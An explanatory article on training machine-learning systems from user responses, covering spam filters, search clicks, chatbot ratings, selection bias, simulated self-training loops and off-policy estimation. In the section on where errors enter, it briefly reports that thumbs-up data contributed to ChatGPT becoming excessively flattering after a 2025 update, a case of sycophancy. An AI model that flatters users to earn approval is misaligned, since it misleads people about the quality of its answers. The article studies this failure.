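# Training on User Feedback: How Responses to a System's Actions Become Labels, and How the Loop Goes Wrong

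## The loop from intervention to label to new model

Training on user feedback means improving a machine-learning system with records of how people respond to what it does. A machine-learning model is a program whose outputs depend on a large set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a collection of examples. In the standard case, people prepare these examples in advance, but many systems in daily use collect much of their data after release. An email service files a message as spam and records whether the recipient takes it out again, a shop recommends a book and records the sale, and a chatbot answers a question and records a thumbs-down. The operator then trains the next version on these records.

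An *intervention* is any action a system takes towards a user or a case, such as a warning, a suggestion, a risk alert or an answer. The *response* is what the user does next. A *label* is the value treated as the right answer or score for a training example, and much of the difficulty of training on user feedback lies in turning responses into labels. The process is a *feedback loop* because the model's outputs affect the responses, which become data for later training.

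### One message, followed round the loop

A furniture shop emails a customer who is waiting for a delivery date. The customer's spam filter turns the message into features, such as the words in the subject line and the sender's address. The model uses these to compute a probability, say 0.93, that the message is spam. This is above the operator's threshold of 0.9, so the filter intervenes by moving the message to the spam folder. The customer finds it there and clicks "not spam". The service stores the message with the label "good", and at the next update the training program lowers the weights of the features that had raised the score. The shop's next message scores 0.6 and lands in the inbox, where the customer can read it, ignore it or complain about it.

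Now suppose the customer never opens the spam folder, so the service has no click to record. The filter may have been right, or it may have hidden a message from the shop that the customer wanted, and the log is the same in both cases. If the operator counts silence as agreement, a mistake enters the training data as a correct verdict, and the next version will probably repeat it with more confidence. The customer also loses the message for good, a risk that Cormack and Lynam stress in *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*. Sculley's *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) studies the case where users never check the spam folder and the filter gets labels only for the mail it let through. This can cripple simple learning methods that adjust their weights only after a mistake.

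The lack of a spam report is also ambiguous. A service with a "report spam" button may treat every unreported message as good, but some users delete junk without reporting it, and others report it a week later. In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz (2009) suspect that such labels contain more errors than those people give when asked directly. The spam track of TREC, a US-government-supported series of evaluations for search and filtering software, included delayed reports in its tests. *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Virus Bulletin, 2007) describes a baseline test that simulated an ideal user who reports every error at once, and a second test that withheld the correct label until the filter had classified about 1,000 further messages.

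### Telling "no" from "not seen"

Google's engineers met the same difficulty around 2010 with Priority Inbox, a Gmail feature that ranks mail by how likely the recipient is to act on it. Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, in *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, describe the complete loop. For each message the model estimates a probability *p* that the user will open it, reply to it or otherwise act on it within a certain window after delivery. The window begins less than a day after delivery and closes some days later. The system then computes an error *e* from what the user did:

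- *e* = 1 − *p* if the user acted on the message within the window;
- *e* = −*p* if the user had an opportunity to see it and did not act;
- *e* = 0 if the user had no such opportunity, or if the action fell outside the window.

Suppose the model gave a message a probability of 0.3. If the user opens the message, the error is 0.7, and the update raises the score of similar messages. If the user visits Gmail but doesn't open it, the error is −0.3, and the update lowers the score by a smaller step. If the user never logs in, the error is zero and the weights don't change. Applying this rule requires an extra pass through the data to find when each user was last active. The rule is still an approximation, since a person can be active in Gmail without noticing a particular message.

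Opening a message is *implicit feedback*, ordinary behaviour that the system treats as a judgement. Clicking "not spam" is *explicit feedback*, a response the user gives to judge the system. Priority Inbox used both, but manual corrections changed the weights more than opens did. This makes sense because users open plenty of mail that they would not call important.

Explicit feedback is biased too. By the implicit measure, the system misclassified about 20% of messages. On 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand, a single model for everybody was wrong 45% of the time, and personal models with personal thresholds were wrong 31% of the time. The error rates on marked messages are so much higher partly because, as Aberdeen and colleagues acknowledge, people mostly mark a message when the system has got it wrong. Marked messages are therefore a poor sample of all mail, but they are still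 useful for comparing models.

### Why operators do not simply hire annotators

Alternatively, people can label a fixed dataset before release, as the TREC organisers did for their 2005 collection. They took messages from Enron, the energy company, that were made public during a criminal investigation, and labelled each one using a written definition of spam. Every filter can then be tested on the same messages and labels, and anyone can repeat the test.

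A good filter also labels mail more accurately than users do. Cormack and Kołcz cite error rates of 3% to 7% for people whom researchers asked to classify mail, while a good filter got less than 0.5% of the TREC collection wrong. Label errors matter most when an operator wants to know how well a filter works. Suppose 6% of the labels are wrong. A filter with a true error rate of 0.5% could then appear to have a rate anywhere from 5.5% to 6.5%, and one with a true rate of 1% anywhere from 5% to 7%, so the worse filter could appear to be the better one. They advise training on the labels that users naturally produce, errors included, and measuring performance on cleaner ones.

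The case for the loop therefore rests partly on price and volume, not on the quality of any single label. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a study by academic researchers with the marketplace eBay, describes user feedback as cheaper than feedback from trained annotators, available at larger scale, closer to the context of use and potentially more representative. The last advantage is uncertain because the people who press feedback buttons may differ from those who do not.

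Closeness to the context of use is perhaps the better argument, because an outsider often cannot know the right answer. Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues (2008), in *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*, asked students to sort Enron employees' messages into folders. On average, the students chose the same folder as the original owner only 64.2% of the time. The problem is sharper with spam, because some customers welcome a newsletter that others consider junk, and an annotator could not supply a single right label for such mail. Chang, Yih and McCann (2008), in *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*, grouped near-identical messages to users of Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, and compared the labels recipients gave them. Groups on which recipients disagreed made up 21.2% of all mail, or 8.1% when counting only groups with substantial disagreement on both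 sides. Some of the disagreement in the higher figure may be plain error.

Conditions also change after release. *Distribution shift* is a change in the data a model receives compared with its training data. Spam filters face it constantly because spammers see which messages get through and rewrite theirs, so a filter trained on last month's mail is already somewhat out of date. A hospital that scores patients' risk of deteriorating has similar reasons to want the loop. Its patients, laboratory equipment and treatments change over the years, and a score developed at another hospital may fit its wards badly. Staff already record what happens to each patient during ordinary care, so the labels take little extra work.

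A middle course between using annotators and using the raw log is to ask users to label randomly chosen items. Chang and colleagues describe how Hotmail did this with its Feedback Loop programme, which polled more than 200,000 volunteers daily. Hotmail picked a message at random from a volunteer's incoming mail, whether it was bound for the inbox, the junk folder or deletion, and sent the volunteer a special copy with a request to label it good or spam. Each volunteer received at most one request a day. The programme produced about 2.7 million labelled messages for April and May 2007, including mail that recipients would otherwise never have looked at. The sample still excluded mail from known spammers, which Hotmail rejected before sampling.

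### From relevance feedback to chatbots

The idea is older than email. In the 1960s researchers on automatic document search noticed that people rarely phrase a good query at the first attempt. Rocchio and Salton (1965), in *Information search optimization and interactive retrieval techniques*, argued that users differ in their needs and that the system should therefore give them a role in determining the search strategy. Rocchio's method, relevance feedback, lets the user mark some of the first results as relevant or not and then rewrites the query automatically. The method represents queries and documents as lists of term weights. In the general form that Salton and Buckley (1990), in *Improving Retrieval Performance by Relevance Feedback*, give, the new query is

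*Q′* = α*Q* + β*R* − γ*N*

where *Q* is the old query, *R* combines the documents the user marked relevant, *N* combines those marked not relevant, and the three multipliers set how much each counts. In their small example the query "retrieval of information" has weight 0.7 on "retrieval" and 0.3 on "information". The user marks as relevant a document with weights 0.2 and 0.8. With α and β at one half and no irrelevant documents, the new query has weights 0.45 and 0.55, and so has moved towards the document the user liked.

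Relevance feedback already contains the intervention, the response and the update, but the update changes only one person's query, not the search program. It also raised an early version of a problem in testing, because the revised query retrieves the documents the user has just approved and ranks them higher. The results look better, but the user gains nothing. Salton and Buckley therefore removed every document the user had already seen, and then compared the old query with the new one. They also wrote that nobody had yet used the method on a large scale, apart from some special-purpose applications.

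Web search made it possible to collect feedback on a large scale. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Joachims observed that users rarely give explicit feedback and that expert judgements are expensive, whereas a search engine can log clicks at almost no cost. But a click depends on the ranking as well as on the page, since hardly anyone scrolls to a result far below the first screen. Joachims therefore treated clicks as comparisons between results. If a user clicks results 1, 3 and 7, the user has presumably seen result 2 and passed over it, so result 3 is probably more relevant than result 2, and result 7 more relevant than results 2, 4, 5 and 6. The clicks give no information about result 8, which the user may never have reached. After a couple of hundred training examples of this kind, a search engine for one group of users gave that group better rankings than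 Google did. Unlike Rocchio's method, this one changed the ranking function itself, so it affected every later search.

A year later, Fails and Olsen's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003) proposed a much tighter cycle, in which a user trains a classifier, looks at its output and corrects it. Their tool, Crayons, let people create camera-based interfaces by painting on images. By 2008 ordinary software was using the idea, and Stumpf and colleagues named the spam filter in Apple's Mail as a prime example of a system that keeps adapting to its users after deployment.

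Chatbot developers often add an intermediate step. They train a *reward model*, a separate model that predicts how people will judge an output, and use its scores to train the chatbot. They can then get a very large number of training scores from a limited number of human judgements, but any errors in the reward model's predictions of people's judgements will also be in the scores.

### Where errors can enter

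Cui, Koppol and colleagues, in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, point out that a system's behaviour may affect the person's response, which affects the training data and so the system's later behaviour. An error at one point can therefore affect every later step. The system's choice of intervention determines which responses it can observe, so the operator learns little about the alternatives. The intervention may then alter the outcome that serves as the label, as when an alert prompts a treatment that prevents the predicted emergency. The label may also misrepresent the response, since some people report a newsletter as spam because that is easier than unsubscribing. Some responses may be dishonest, so Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor (2008) proposed a filter that relies on spam reports from users with a trustworthy record.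 The update can give too much weight to a few recent or vocal users, or make the system worse at something the previous version did well. If the labels measure approval, training can favour outputs that please people over outputs that are right. Frik and colleagues recount that OpenAI named thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as one contributor when a 2025 update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The new version may then change what people see, expect and do, so the next round of data comes from users it has already influenced.

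## Reading a user's response as a label

The operator sees a user's response as an event in a log, such as a click, a deleted line or a new message, and needs rules to turn these events into labels. The rules specify which events count, how long the system waits for them, which output gets the credit or blame, and what value an output gets when the user does nothing. Priority Inbox's three-line formula covered all of these choices for email. The choices are harder for a chatbot or a coding assistant, and two operators can derive opposite labels from the same log.

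Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether she can return a lamp. The chatbot asks when she bought it, then tells her that the return period has ended. She clicks thumbs-up and leaves. Two days later she writes again, annoyed, because the shop's website gives a longer period. The operator will record the conversation as a success if they close the record on the first evening, but as a failure if they wait a week and read her later messages.

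GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports an early and a late measure for Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. The acceptance rate counts a suggestion as soon as the programmer takes it, while "accepted and retained characters" counts only text that is still there later. A programmer may accept a suggestion just to read it properly and then delete it, which only the later measure would reflect. A new Copilot model raised the acceptance rate by 12% and retained characters by 20%. However, the later measure takes longer to produce a label, and a line may disappear because the programmer dropped the whole feature.

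In the lamp conversation, the customer gave the thumbs-up to the final answer, although that answer depended on the chatbot's earlier question. According to Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), people often skip rating a clarifying question and react to the final answer, so a model trained to predict ratings favours long answers over questions. An operator could apply the rating to the whole conversation instead, but that would also reward any mistakes the user had to correct. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, assume that feedback concerns the latest answer, but acknowledge that people sometimes mean an earlier one.

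### What each kind of response reveals

| Response | Frequency | Delay | What it can reveal | A likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Rare | Seconds | The user's overall verdict | A complaint about the product counts against the software |
| Click | Common in search and shops, scarce in chatbots | Seconds | Which visible option looked most promising | An attractive title counts as a good result |
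| Edit | Common in writing and coding tools | Seconds to days | What the user wanted instead | A change of mind counts as an error |
| Retry | Common in chatbots | Seconds to minutes | That the first answer fell short | A request for a second idea counts as a complaint |
| Follow-up message | Common in long conversations | Seconds to days | What was wrong, and sometimes the right answer | Polite thanks count as success |
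| Takeover of a robot | Rare if the robot works well | Almost none | That failure seemed close, and what the person did instead | A cautious supervisor's early takeover counts as a robot error |

Users repeat or rephrase a request far more often than they click a dislike button. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) searched 40,000 conversations with a Chinese AI assistant for signs of dissatisfaction. They found 10,337 repeated requests, 4,773 rephrased ones, 199 complaints and 187 dismissals, but only 65 clicks on the dislike button. An operator who used only the button would have one label for about every 230 repeated or rephrased requests. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites 1–3% as the share of users who give ratings such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It also examines mouse movements as a substitute, since the mouse follows the reader's gaze more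 closely in long answers that require scrolling.

Common signals need more interpretation. Hong and colleagues also counted 756 cases of "skimming", in which a user writes again too soon to have read the answer. Their rule flags an answer if

*t* / *n* < 0.15 and *t* < 30,

where *t* is the number of seconds before the user's next message and *n* is the length of the answer. If *n* counts characters, a reply within 15 seconds to a 100-character answer counts as skimming, and for anything above 200 characters the 30-second limit applies. They set these thresholds using cases in which the user skimmed and then clicked dislike. But a fast reader who finds the answer in the first line and moves on would trigger the same rule.

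Takeovers matter most where nobody can stop to give a rating. Microsoft's guidance on feedback design warns that asking for feedback can be dangerous while someone is driving a car. When a supervisor takes the controls of a delivery robot, the steering itself is a correction that shows what the robot should do from that moment on. But the robot's mistake usually came earlier. If it turned into the wrong lane four seconds before the takeover, a rule that penalises only its last action before the takeover will penalise the wrong one.

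### What silence means

Silence is as ambiguous for a chatbot as for a spam filter, since people may leave when they have what they need or when they have given up. Hong and colleagues looked at 2,000 complaints and found that more than 83% of the conversations ended immediately after the assistant replied badly to the complaint. Counting silence as satisfaction would label many of these replies as successes.

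The opposite rule, counting a missing response as a sign of failure, fails as well. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of copying an answer, which suggests that the user found it useful. A satisfied user may also read the answer and copy nothing, so the log contains probable successes but no definite failures. The chance that a user copies something also depends on the task. People copy facts into documents, but they rarely copy anything from casual conversation, however much they enjoy it. An operator who counts every uncopied answer as bad will therefore train the model to treat casual conversation as bad.

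Statisticians call data *missing not at random* when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and 1% of the satisfied users and 20% of the others leave a rating. The operator receives 9 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, so satisfaction appears to be 31% when it is 90%. Gaps of this size seem to occur in deployed systems. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a chatbot whose estimated quality was 34% from raw feedback and 83% after correction.

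The paper builds on post-stratification, a standard correction in which the analyst divides all conversations into groups, estimates quality within each group, and averages the estimates, weighting each by the group's true size. This removes the error that arises when one kind of conversation gets far more ratings than another. It can't by itself correct the error that arises if, within a group, the people who rate are unhappier than those who don't.

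The direction of the bias is also hard to predict. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* expects most ratings to follow failures. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which uses thumbs ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, expects very good and very bad conversations to be overrepresented. Microsoft likewise warns that users with moderate views may stay silent.

### Asking for a rating

The design of a feedback form affects how many people answer and what their answers mean. Frik and colleagues inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 8 had no feedback form. They also tested a prototype with 13 eBay users. Thumbs below the output worked best. Everyone noticed them, and most people preferred them to the alternatives. A five-star scale seemed too fine for the question.

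The test also showed that it can be unclear what a rating refers to, which later analysis cannot fully resolve. Participants disagreed about whether they were rating the text on the screen or the whole feature, and their interpretations varied even more when the AI had produced both text and a list of products. Frik and colleagues suggest a separate button for each part, although some of eBay's own experts thought this could also cause confusion. A button label such as "Share feedback on image" is easy to add and removes some of the ambiguity.

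A thumbs-down alone doesn't explain what was wrong, so it helps to give users a list of reasons to choose from, but the wording needs care. Most participants didn't realise they could choose several reasons, and some took "Do you have any other feedback?" to mean that the text box was only for problems missing from the list. People with a serious complaint, such as harmful content, sometimes ignored the thumbs and looked for another way to report it. An operator who trains only on thumbs could therefore miss some of the worst failures.

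Asking for feedback can also change how people see the system. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) analysed responses from 153 people who each checked 90 photographs on which a program had supposedly marked human faces. The researchers had drawn the marks by hand. In half of the conditions, participants could correct the marks and were told the program would learn from their corrections. In the others, they only said whether each result was right. Depending on the condition, accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%, but everyone saw 18 errors in total.

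Participants who made corrections trusted the program less and thought it less accurate, even when it improved. The effect was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing an error makes it more memorable. Participants had to review every image, so the result may not apply to an optional thumbs button. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that feedback forms build trust. The evidence from Frik and colleagues that they do is largely what participants told interviewers.

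### Whether the labels improve a model

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) reports an early test on real users at eBay, which translates product titles for its customers. Customers rated 69,412 titles translated from English into Spanish on a five-star scale, and half of the titles received top marks. Three bilingual experts then rated 1,000 of the titles, and their average scores did not correlate with the customers' (−0.05). The experts also agreed poorly with one another, so part of the problem was that the titles were hard to rate consistently. Customers may have been rating the photograph, the product or their purchase rather than the translation.

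Training directly on the star ratings gave a BLEU score of 28.19, compared with 28.38 before training. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human reference. Training on randomly shuffled ratings also gave 28.19. A second method, which trained on five-star translations as if they were correct, reached 34.35. Training on the same number of randomly selected translations reached 34.16, so the model had gained from seeing more product titles, whatever their ratings.

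Searches gave a more useful signal. When a customer typed a query in Spanish and clicked a translated title, Kreutzer and colleagues gave each word in the title a 1 if it matched the query and a 0 if it did not. For example, one customer searched for a bicycle lock with the word *candado*, but the translated title used *cerradura*, so training on this signal would favour *candado*. After training, 68% of query words appeared in the translations, compared with 46% before training and 63% for the best model that had not used this signal. BLEU was almost the same as after training on all the translations (34.52 against 34.39). The model therefore learned the customers' vocabulary more than it learned to translate better in general, because the query supplied information that a click alone lacks.

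Chatbot users give richer feedback, since they often write what went wrong. Liu and colleagues studied two public collections of conversations and found that feedback made up more than half of the users' later messages. Feedback was hard to detect automatically. On fully annotated conversations, their model sorted messages into praise, complaint and neither with an accuracy of only 55%. Praise was also a risky label, because some users praised a chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused.

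They therefore concentrated on complaints. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrote 20,000 answers that users had complained about, either using the complaint or from scratch. They then trained two smaller models on the rewritten answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people, using the complaints improved results in three of four comparisons. One model scored 6.86 out of 10 with them and 6.38 without. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users, using the complaints worsened results in all four comparisons. The same model scored 23.4 with them and 28.0 without. One possible reason is that WildBench's requests are already precise, and a model that has learned to infer unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

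Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (September 2026) argued in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the fault lay in the evaluation. They planted errors in good answers, for example by deleting the condition that limits a database command to inactive accounts. They then asked a larger and a smaller model to improve the answers with or without a user's comment. The larger model fixed 86% of the errors without feedback and 96% with it, while the smaller model fixed 43% and 78%. On 1,000 real complaints, feedback raised the rate from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

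More detailed feedback helped more. In a smaller test with the planted errors, explaining how to fix the error raised the smaller model's success rate by 32 percentage points, describing the problem raised it by 17, and saying only that something was wrong, which is closest to a thumbs-down, raised it by 10. More than half of the real complaints were also unsuitable as general lessons. For example, if a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe may still suit other people.

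Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had another model choose the better of two revisions when only the revision written with feedback had fixed the problem. On real conversations, it chose correctly 34% of the time for the larger model's revisions and 54% for the smaller model's. Revisions written without feedback made more stylistic changes, which seem to have influenced the judging model's choices. Hong and colleagues found a related weakness when they had 26 models predict whether users had liked an answer. The best model recognised 89% of the good answers but only 62% of the bad ones.

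This is good evidence that users notice problems that models miss, although "cannot detect" is too strong when a model repairs 86% of planted errors unaided. The figures for real complaints are less reliable than those for planted errors, because a model judged whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human annotator's. The paper also doesn't overturn the earlier result, because no models were trained in the study. A request to label a chart's axis will help to repair that chart, but may do little for the next user's request. A biased judge might explain some of the poor results on WildBench, but the same judge's scores showed gains on MT-Bench.

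### When polite thanks become lessons

Small errors in reading responses can build up if a model trains on its own labels every night. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested this in November 2026 with small language models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights and only simulated users. Each day a model attempted 30 tasks, a judge chose the attempts worth learning from, and at night the model trained on those. Kongsilp carried out 127 of these runs, called "lives", which lasted from 14 days to a year.

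Most took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a suitable product. The first experiment compared ways of choosing the lessons. An untrained model scored about 13 out of 100, and after 14 days the averages were:

- 63 when the judge knew the true outcome;
- 42 when a fixed rule read the simulated user's verdict without error;
- 27 when the model judged its own work;
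- 23 when the model judged its own work and also saw the user's words;
- 14 with no training.

Both kinds of self-judgement did well at first, reaching averages of 55 and 45 by day 7, and then declined. Five runs that combined self-judgement with the user's words continued for a year and ended at an average of 5. A single run that used the true outcome ended at 61. Changing the design of the trainable part of the model did not prevent the decline.

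Kongsilp then gave the job to a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction, and whose weights never changed. In the first experiment, users reacted plainly to the result. The model being trained averaged 40 after 14 days, against 16 with self-judgement, though with five runs each the difference could be chance. The next experiment used a second version of the separate model and more lifelike users, who sometimes gave up politely. One of them wanted loafers in size 6.5, and the model being trained bought nothing. The user replied "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left. The separate model gave this reaction the top score, so the failed attempt became a training example. In three of the five runs, the model trained on one to three such reactions on the first night, and its score fell to 0–3 the next day and never recovered. The other two runs reached 55 and 57.

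A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. But it also rejected more genuine approval, leaving about two lessons a day, compared with about twenty from the true outcome. Four of its five runs scored 53–60 after two weeks, and the fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up. By day 60 the other four had dropped to 9–22, even though few of their lessons were failures, and Kongsilp did not establish why.

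Across 97 of the 14-day runs in WebShop, runs with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons generally ended with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, since a model that has already collapsed produces little except failures. The first night is a fairer test because all runs start from about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a separate reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended at 0–3. Only one of the other thirteen ended below 28, and that run had never learned anything.

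These numbers do not measure how often real users would cause a collapse. Kongsilp wrote the rules for how often the shoppers were polite, vague or silent, and another language model worded the lifelike reactions. The third reader's instructions included an example very close to the reaction the second had misread. The task was also narrow. In successful runs the system mostly learned to complete a purchase, and in collapsed runs it stopped buying. The experiments do show one way a loop can fail quickly, and real users do thank people for unsuccessful help.

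### What the user could not see

In the last experiment, the models handled customer service for a simulated airline and a simulated shop in a test called τ²-bench. The customer could see the conversation but not the company's database, so they could not check whether the agent had made the right change. One customer asked to cancel all upcoming flights and thanked the agent warmly, although it had failed to complete the task. The third reader correctly interpreted such thanks as approval, but 80% of the lessons it accepted were failures.

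The larger model's success rate across all test tasks fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Training on true outcomes also lowered it, to 13%, perhaps because most of the successful examples came from the airline and the model lost skill elsewhere. With three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The gap was clearer on airline tasks, where the model trained on true outcomes ended at 35% and the other at 2%.

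Interpreting the reactions better would not have solved this, because a response cannot reflect what the user did not know. An eBay customer who reads only Spanish can judge whether a title is fluent, but not whether it matches the English. The woman with the lamp gave a thumbs-up to an answer she had no reason to doubt. Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only where the user could check the result, and adding verified outcomes where they exist. Later events, such as a returned product or a cancelled booking, might reveal some of these failures, but the operator would have to wait for them. Kongsilp has not yet tested whether a model can learn from such events over a long period.

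## Why the system gets labels only for what it chose to do

A user's response labels only the action that prompted it, even when the system interprets the response perfectly. When a coding assistant suggests one way to finish a line, the log records what the programmer did with that suggestion, but not how they would have responded to others, one of which they might have preferred. This is called *partial feedback*. The spam filter whose users never open the spam folder is an extreme case, because one of its two actions, sending a message to that folder, never gets a label.

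The usual mathematical model is the *contextual bandit*, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of machines learns only what the chosen one pays. In each round the system observes a context *x*, such as the code on the screen, chooses an action *a*, and receives a reward *r*, for example 1 if the programmer accepts the suggestion and 0 otherwise. A *policy* π gives the probability π(*a*|*x*) of each action in each context. The *propensity* *p* is the probability with which the system chose the action it took. In the simplest version, actions don't affect later rounds, which is a poor assumption when users tire of interruptions.

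An operator usually has a log from an old policy and wants to know how well a new one would do. Off-policy evaluation estimates the new policy's average reward from the old log, without deploying it. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) explains that off-policy learning then searches for the policy with the best estimate.

### Correcting for what the system preferred

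Suppose an assistant can make suggestion A or suggestion B, and it chooses A with probability 0.9. Over 1,000 occasions it shows A 900 times, and programmers accept it 270 times. It shows B 100 times, and they accept it 40 times. Raw acceptances favour A by 270 to 40, but A was on the screen nine times as often. The inverse propensity estimate of a new policy's value corrects for this:

*V*(π) = the mean of *r* × π(*a*|*x*) / *p* over all occasions in the log.

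For the policy "always show A", π(*a*|*x*) is 1 when the assistant showed A and 0 otherwise. Each accepted A counts as 1/0.9, so the 270 acceptances add up to 300, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of 0.30. For "always show B", each acceptance counts as 1/0.1, or 10. The 40 acceptances add up to 400, which gives an estimate of 0.40, so B is the better suggestion.

Simple acceptance rates (270 of 900 and 40 of 100) would have given the same answers here, but they can mislead when the propensity depends on the context. Suppose instead that the assistant shows A to beginners with probability 0.9 and to experts with probability 0.1.

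| Occasions | A shown | A accepted | B shown | B accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 with beginners | 450 | 270 | 50 | 35 |
| 500 with experts | 50 | 10 | 450 | 135 |

Both groups prefer B: beginners accept 60% of A and 70% of B, and experts accept 20% of A and 30% of B. Yet the overall acceptance rate is 56% for A and 34% for B, because the assistant showed A mostly to beginners, who accept more of both. Weighting each acceptance by the inverse of the probability that the assistant would show that option to that user gives 40% for A and 50% for B, the rates we would expect if everyone saw both.

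However, the formula's estimates are noisier for options the system rarely showed. In the first example, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 0.016 for A and 0.062 for B. If B's propensity had been 0.01, its estimate would rest on about ten showings. Each acceptance would move the estimate by 0.1, and the standard error would be about 0.20. At a propensity of zero, B never appears in the log, so the formula returns zero however good B may be.

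*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) illustrates the problem using an example with 10,000 possible actions. If the system chooses among them uniformly, small logs often produce estimates close to zero or one. If it samples promising actions more often, the estimates are closer to the truth, but the operator needs some idea beforehand of which actions are promising.

A common remedy is the doubly robust estimate, which *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* describes as a default in many studies. It starts from a model's prediction of the reward and applies the weights only to the prediction's errors. Suppose a model predicts that programmers will accept B 35% of the time. That would be 35 acceptances in 100 showings, but the log has 40. The five extra acceptances count ten times each, which adds 50/1,000, or 0.05, to the predicted 0.35, so the estimate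 is again 0.40. The standard error falls from 0.062 to about 0.049. If the propensity is zero, however, the estimate is only the model's prediction, and the log has no data to check it against.

Many logs also lack the propensities, so researchers have to estimate those too. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) did this with records from teaching software, to find better ways of choosing questions without experimenting on students. When a new teaching policy differed greatly from the logged one, the estimation methods gave conflicting results. The paper therefore recommends that teaching systems deliberately include some exploration in their logs, although this still requires mild experimentation on students.

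### Results that nobody looked at

In a ranked list, which items get labels also depends on where users look. The comparisons that Joachims drew from clicks in 2002 accounted for this only partly, because they could provide evidence against the existing order but not for it. According to *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016), training on such comparisons tends to reverse the ranking unless engineers add further rules.

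They proposed weighting clicks instead. Here the propensity is the probability that the user looked at a result, and their basic model assumes that this depends only on the result's rank. If users look at the tenth result 10% of the time, a click there counts ten times as much as a click on a result that everyone sees. The operator then trains the system to rank clicked results near the top, using these weights. Results without clicks need no label, so the operator doesn't have to decide whether the user rejected them or never saw them.

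To estimate how often people look at each rank, Joachims and colleagues swapped the top result with a randomly chosen lower one in some searches. Suppose a page gets clicks in 20% of searches when it is first and in 5% when the swap puts it sixth. The page is the same, so users must look at the sixth position about a quarter as often as the first. Swapping two results changes the list less than shuffling all of it, and the system can collect its main training data without any swaps.

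They tested the method on a working search engine for scientific articles, using 21 days of clicks for training and seven days of swaps. In the test, each user saw a list that mixed results from two rankers, and the ranker whose results drew more clicks won the search. The weighted ranker won 95 searches, lost 60 and tied 102 against a ranker trained on the same clicks without weights. It won 87, lost 48 and tied 83 against the engine's hand-tuned ranker.

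In simulations with relevance judgements from Yahoo, extra clicks hardly improved the ranking without weights, because they all had the same bias. With very few clicks, however, the unweighted method did better, because a handful of heavily weighted clicks could dominate the rest. Joachims and colleagues reduced this problem by setting a minimum propensity, which limits the weight of any click but adds some bias. Overestimating a small propensity was tolerable, but underestimating it could give a stray click enormous influence.

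*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) extends this idea to systems that always show the same ranking in the same context. Its method evaluates new rankings using the randomness in users' clicks, since the system's own choices have none. This greatly reduces the need for randomised logs, but clicks still provide no evidence about items that no user saw.

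### Defendants and borrowers

When a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court. A risk score that predicts missed court dates can therefore be trained only on people who were released. Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the *selective labels* problem in 2017, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses their bail example. The judge's decision only partly determines who is released, because some defendants can't or don't pay the bail the judge sets. Lenders have a similar gap in their data because they observe repayment only on the loans they make.

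The gap is harder to correct than in the coding example because the person deciding may know things that the data omit. Suppose two defendants have identical records, and the judge releases the one whose employer came to court to vouch for him. If the employer's support is a good sign, released defendants with that record will do better than the detained ones would have. A model trained on the released group will then underestimate the risk of the detained group. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that borrowers also have private information when they decide whether to accept a loan.

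Propensities calculated from the recorded facts can't remove this error. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when judges use unrecorded information, the data may narrow a model's performance only to a range of values. Getting a single value requires that release be unrelated to the outcome among defendants with the same recorded facts, and that every kind of defendant have some chance of release.

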